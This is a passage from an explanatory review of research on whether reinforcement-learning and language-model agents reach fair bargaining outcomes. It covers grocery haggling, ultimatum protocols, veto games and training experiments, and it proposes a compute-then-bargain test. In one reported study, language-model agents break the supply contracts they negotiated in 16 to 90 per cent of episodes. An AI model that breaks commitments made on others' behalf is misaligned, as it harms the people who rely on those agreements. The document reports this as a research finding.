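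*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in Clean Up, another test of cooperation, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Agents rewarded for their own apples earned nothing, while agents rewarded for the group's total earned 970. A third group, whose members kept part of their own reward and shared the rest, earned 1,780. The agents rewarded for the group's total did worse than this third group even though that total was their goal, so their training missed better policies that the same kind of network could represent.

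Guo and colleagues also made such comparisons much faster to run. Their software simulates a billion steps of a simple game in under three hours, compared with about 150 hours or more for the older software they tested. Measuring an interaction takes many runs because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four averages. If a strong player's share varied between groups of agents with a standard deviation of 0.05, 200 groups per cell would give each average a standard error of 0.0035 and the interaction one of 0.007. That would be enough to detect the invented interaction of 0.03, but not one of 0.01.

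## Do language-model agents miss fair outcomes for the same reasons?

A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and its developers then tune it with human feedback. Researchers who want it to bargain usually describe the game in a prompt and let it play without further training. Because its training text includes a good deal of game theory, it can often state the Nash bargaining solution when asked.

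Capacity and learning mean something different for language-model agents. Nobody can list the policies that a network this large can compute, so the practical question about capacity is whether the model can work out the fair solution when asked. "Learning" here covers the original training on text, the later tuning and the prompt, which can change how a model plays without changing its weights.

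### Bargaining over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over items such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and the difference between them is the surplus. In each of up to six rounds, both sides submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint of the two. Without a deal, both get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution in this game is the price halfway between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum, which gives each side half the surplus.

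Five models each played both roles, with 80 negotiations for every information condition. The table shows how far the average deal price was from the Nash solution, as a fraction of the surplus. Adding 0.5 to a figure gives the seller's average share.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.019 | −0.210 | +0.182 | −0.027 |
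| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.064 | −0.212 | +0.145 | −0.030 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.039 | −0.169 | +0.126 | +0.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.001 | −0.092 | +0.166 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.068 | −0.083 | +0.151 | +0.096 |

With full information, average prices were close to the Nash solution. When only one side knew both limits, the less-informed side got the better deal. With Claude Opus 4.7, for example, buyers who didn't know the seller's minimum got 71 per cent of the surplus.

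Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side concedes towards an ambitious opening offer from the uninformed side. Wrong guesses about the fair price explain little, because the deviations change by no more than 0.03 when they are measured from a midpoint based on the agents' own beliefs.

They describe the uninformed side's advantage as the opposite of what game theory predicts, but that prediction comes from models with take-it-or-leave-it offers or strategic delay. These agents make simultaneous offers. A seller who expects a low bid does best to match it if it covers the seller's minimum, so a stubborn, uninformed buyer can do well against a perfectly rational seller.

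The rules don't favour the midpoint under full information either. If both sides name the same price in the last round, neither can gain by changing its offer, wherever that price lies between their limits. A buyer, for example, would lose the deal by bidding less and pay more by bidding higher. Splitting the difference is one equilibrium among many, and the models may choose it simply because people often do.

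As in weighted voting, the averages can hide very unequal deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that every model earned about half the surplus on average across the buyer and seller roles. That would happen however unequal the deals were, because the two shares of each deal add up to one and nearly all negotiations ended in a deal.

### Who makes the last offer?

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models, some of them newer, under a different protocol. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer and a seller take turns to make offers, with a limit of two, four or six messages in total. The last message can only accept or refuse. If the seller's cost is $c$, the buyer's value is $v$ and they agree on a price $p$, the outcome scores

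$$W = \frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}$$

This is the product that the Nash solution maximises, rescaled so that an equal split scores 1. A split of 96 to 4 scores about 0.15, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

When bargaining is limited to two messages, it is the ultimatum game. When both sides knew $c$ and $v$, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3 per cent of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4 per cent if the buyer did. Both results are about as far from the Nash solution as an agreement can be, but they almost exactly match the usual equilibrium prediction for this protocol.

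Allowing more messages shouldn't change the prediction. The message limit is always even, so whoever starts also makes the last offer, and waiting doesn't shrink the surplus. A starter who knows this can reject every earlier offer and then demand nearly the whole surplus.

Most models didn't play close to the equilibrium. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the limit from two messages to six under full information, the average score of GPT-6 Sol's agreements rose from 0.06 to 0.83, and that of Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.24 to 0.92. Grok 4.7 stayed closer to the equilibrium, which is the play the rules reward, but its outcomes look much less fair. Its sellers got 98.7 per cent when they started and 17.4 per cent when they didn't. Training the other models to look further ahead could therefore make their agreements less equal.

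A trained preference for equal splits can't fully explain the balanced agreements, because GPT-6 Sol kept nearly everything when there was only one offer. The model may have failed to work backwards from the last message, or a longer conversation may have led it to copy the way people haggle. Asking it what it would offer and accept at each remaining step would help distinguish these two explanations.

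Erdogan and colleagues also scored the most balanced offer that either side made, whether or not the other side accepted it. For Grok 4.7 with six messages, full information raised this score from 0.79 to 0.97, while the average score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Grok's agents can therefore make balanced offers. But an offer near the middle may just be one step in a series of concessions, so it doesn't show that the agent had identified the fair solution.

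GPT-5.1 seems to have understood the value of the last offer, at least sometimes. With six messages and full information, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 when the agents knew only whether a profitable price existed. In 13 of those 17, the starter demanded more in that offer than it had before.

### Information that the agents don't use

An experiment by Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, comes close to a given-answer test. Copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups. One of them asked for a plan, another put a single plan to the vote, and a "no" from any of the three left every group with its fallback payoff. The proposer could see all the payoffs. These are the figures from one game:

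| Plan | Proposer | Group that made the request | Third group | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 2,880 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 640 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 | Negative |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The proposer chose the plan that would have given it 77 points. The group that stood to lose 9 points voted against the plan, so the proposer got 41. It could have gotten 57 from the other compromise.

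In 60 such games, Ali gave one copy of the proposer an extra column showing how many groups would gain from each plan. Another copy saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that all three votes were needed, but not the column. Plans that benefited everyone passed in 31 games with the column and in 6 without it. The proposers caused all the failures, because the voters accepted every plan that benefited everyone and the group that stood to lose vetoed all the others.

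Counting how many of three numbers exceed three others is easy, so the proposers were probably able to do it. They seem not to have made the comparison, or not to have used it. The extra column may have worked only as a hint to choose a plan marked 3. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so picking at random would have succeeded half the time, and proposers did hardly better than that even with the column.

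The column also didn't show which plan was fair. Both compromises had a 3, although in the example the requested plan has the largest product of gains, which makes it the Nash bargaining solution. A selfish proposer who predicts the votes correctly should choose the other compromise, which gives it 6 more points. As in weighted voting, the rules create part of the gap.

### Knowing, stating and doing

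A model's internal signals can also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers or affect its actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied three open-weight models in hidden-information games unrelated to fair division. They trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to estimate hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, from each model's internal signals. They also asked the models for the same facts directly.

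The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. An agent that chose its best action based on the probe's estimates would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games. But when Sobotka and colleagues put those estimates in the prompt, the models didn't consistently earn more. So a model may answer wrongly even when its network contains the right information, and may not use that information when it is supplied in the prompt.

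Other experiments support both points. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested a model on a bandit problem, where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The model identified the right option in its written calculations 89 per cent of the time, but it often failed to act on them. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), models stated what they believed about hidden information in several games, and on average their answers were less accurate than if they had kept their initial beliefs.

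Measuring how much an agent loses by not acting on what it knows requires a fair standard of comparison. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that many studies compare agents with a reference policy that has information the agents lack. The same problem arises in bargaining. The true midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits is a reasonable target when both sides know them, but a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can't calculate it. A better reference would be the best policy for a buyer with the same information against the same seller.

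### Training language models to negotiate

Training language models on the results of their own bargaining allows a version of the frozen-partner test. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, with reinforcement learning. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In some runs they trained only the buyer and kept the seller fixed.

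When a buyer that knew both limits was trained against a seller that didn't, the average price fell by 0.45 of the surplus. The buyer's average payoff rose by 0.34 or 0.37, depending on the training method. So the original buyer hadn't been playing its best response, and the same kind of network could represent a much more profitable policy. Where the price had been close to the midpoint, this training would move it away from the Nash solution.

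Some of the gain from training may come from exploiting a partner's mistakes. In one set of runs with a trained seller, the average price ended up above the fixed buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money on average. A partner that was also being trained would presumably stop accepting such prices.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one shared network to play both buyer and seller against itself. After training, the outcome favoured the seller, and the two sides reached fewer deals than before. With full information, prices rose by 0.06 to 0.07 of the surplus. Both roles used the same network and the pricing rule treats them alike, so neither limited capacity nor that rule explains the seller's advantage. Possible causes include how the two roles learned together and what the model had already learned about buyers and sellers from text.

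In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models to imitate recorded negotiations, then used reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made deals less common. Reinforcement learning made deals more common again but lost some of the gain in surplus. Since the network stayed the same, this trade-off came from the training. Bergemann and colleagues trace it to the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a loss.

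Models trained to imitate people can also bargain badly. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) reports that common generative models trained on human negotiations achieve almost none of the available joint gains. It attributes this to the models' structure, which doesn't enforce the axioms of game theory. But a model trained to imitate dialogue isn't rewarded for joint gains, so the training objective could also cause this failure.

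### Instructions that set the goal

The agents in earlier sections got their goal from a reward during training. A language model's goal comes partly from its prompt, and different wording can make the same network play very differently.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Gemini agents in two games about competition rather than fair division. When told to maximise their profit in the current round, the agents settled on the Nash equilibrium. In the game where agents bid for a shared resource, another prompt explained that everyone would gain by bidding less, and told the agents to signal cooperation and punish anyone who exploited it. The agents then came close to the highest joint payoff, so their failure to reach it under the first prompt was not due to a lack of ability.

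In the other game, firms choose how much to produce. In one example with two firms, each firm earns its own quantity times the difference between 15 and the total quantity. In equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25, but each would earn 28.1 if both produced 3.75. The agents each moved from 5 to 3.75 in five rounds.

With more than two firms, the agents cooperated when they could see each other's quantities but became erratic when they could see only the total. Yao and colleagues call the two versions mathematically equivalent, because a firm's profit depends only on its own quantity and the total. They conclude that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness that makes them less than fully rational.

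That conclusion is too strong, because the two versions differ for an agent that wants to cooperate. Agents that saw only the total also weren't told how many firms there were. The best joint plan is for each of $N$ identical firms to produce $15/(2N)$, which is 3.75 for two firms but 2.5 for three. Without knowing $N$, an agent can't calculate its share. It also can't tell which firm has broken an agreement.

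Less obvious wording may matter too. One seller in the grocery experiment had a persona that aimed for a "modest profit", which could make equal splits more likely. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had agents negotiate supply contracts and then carry them out. The agents broke their contracts in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. Telling them not to, or describing penalties in the prompt, reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

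Even an opening price can act somewhat like an instruction. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) tested older models that bargained over a camera. As the buyer, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the buyer made the first offer. The Nash solution depends on what each side could accept, not on the opening price.

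### Which of the earlier tests still work?

Most of the tests for smaller agents have a counterpart for language models, but each brings new complications.

| Earlier test | Version for language models | New complication |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised test | Ask the model to calculate the fair solution | It may recall an answer, or fail to state what it has worked out |
| Given-answer test | Put the fair solution in the prompt | The extra text may suggest a different goal |
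| Lookup table | Restrict play to numbered offers and train a table | The table has no knowledge from text |
| Larger network | Compare models of different sizes | They usually differ in training as well |
| Frozen partners | Train one agent against a fixed copy | It may exploit the copy's mistakes |
| New protocol | Change the rules in the prompt | The model may play by familiar rules instead |

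Ali's experiment shows how to deal with the complication in the given-answer test, by giving both proposers the same reminder and changing only the numbers. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), agents receive compensation based on the Shapley value, which changes their payoffs as well as their information. Better cooperation therefore wouldn't show that they had previously lacked the fair answer.

Changing the protocol is perhaps the most useful test, because researchers can calculate the new equilibrium in advance. In another of Ali's experiments, GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. When every group had to agree, only 2 of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone.

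Memorisation is a new problem for the supervised test, because a model may recognise the glove game or a well-known voting example from a textbook and repeat its solution. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* by designing a new game in which three players trade coloured chips that each player values differently. In the three-colour version, groups of language models achieved 62 per cent of the maximum possible gains and groups of people achieved 59 per cent.

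The language-model agents and the people reached these similar totals by playing differently, so similar scores don't imply the same cause. The agents made cautious offers that gave their partners a lot and were usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer but failed more often. Qian and colleagues used models from 2024 and measured total gains rather than how fairly the players shared them.

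One can also test for memorisation by changing the numbers in a familiar game. In the five-player voting game with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, multiplying the weights and the quota by 7 leaves the Shapley values unchanged, but raising only the quota to 1.1 changes them. A model that calculates the values should get both versions right, but one that has memorised the example may get the rescaled game wrong or give the old answer for the new quota.

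In the grocery game, an agent that always splits the surplus equally matches the Nash solution without any knowledge of game theory. But the equal split and the Nash solution differ if one player is risk averse. In the earlier example where the second person values a share at its square root, the Nash solution gives the first person two thirds, while an agent that simply prefers equal amounts would still offer half.

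*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) could help show where a preference for equal splits comes from. It compares base models with versions that have had further tuning, using bargaining games that vary the stakes, the cost of delay and the information available. If only the tuned version of a model preferred equal splits, the tuning would be the likely cause. But one would first have to check that the base model can follow the rules, since its offers might otherwise be unequal only because they are erratic.

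### Compute first, then bargain

The most direct test would compare what a model calculates with how it plays in the same game. For each of many new games, an experimenter could take these steps:

1. In a separate conversation, ask the model to calculate the fair solution.
2. In another, ask it which offers a selfish player should make and accept under the protocol.
3. Have copies of the model bargain without seeing either answer.
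4. Repeat the bargaining with the correct fair solution in the prompt, and then with the correct equilibrium strategy instead.
5. Run every version with an instruction to maximise one's own payoff and again with an instruction to reach a fair division.

If a model gets the fair solution wrong but plays fairly once it has the right answer, the difficulty was probably in the calculation. This is most likely when the value of a deal is hard to work out. In one highly random setting, Sajja and Zimmermann found that only three of nine pairs of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models.

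If the model correctly calculates both the equilibrium and the fair division but plays neither, even when the prompt asks for a fair division, it is failing to use its calculations when it chooses a move. If it plays the equilibrium when told to maximise its own payoff and the fair division when told to be fair, it has done what it was told in both cases. The gap between its selfish play and the fair division then comes from the game's rules and the goal in the prompt, and more training in negotiation probably wouldn't close it.
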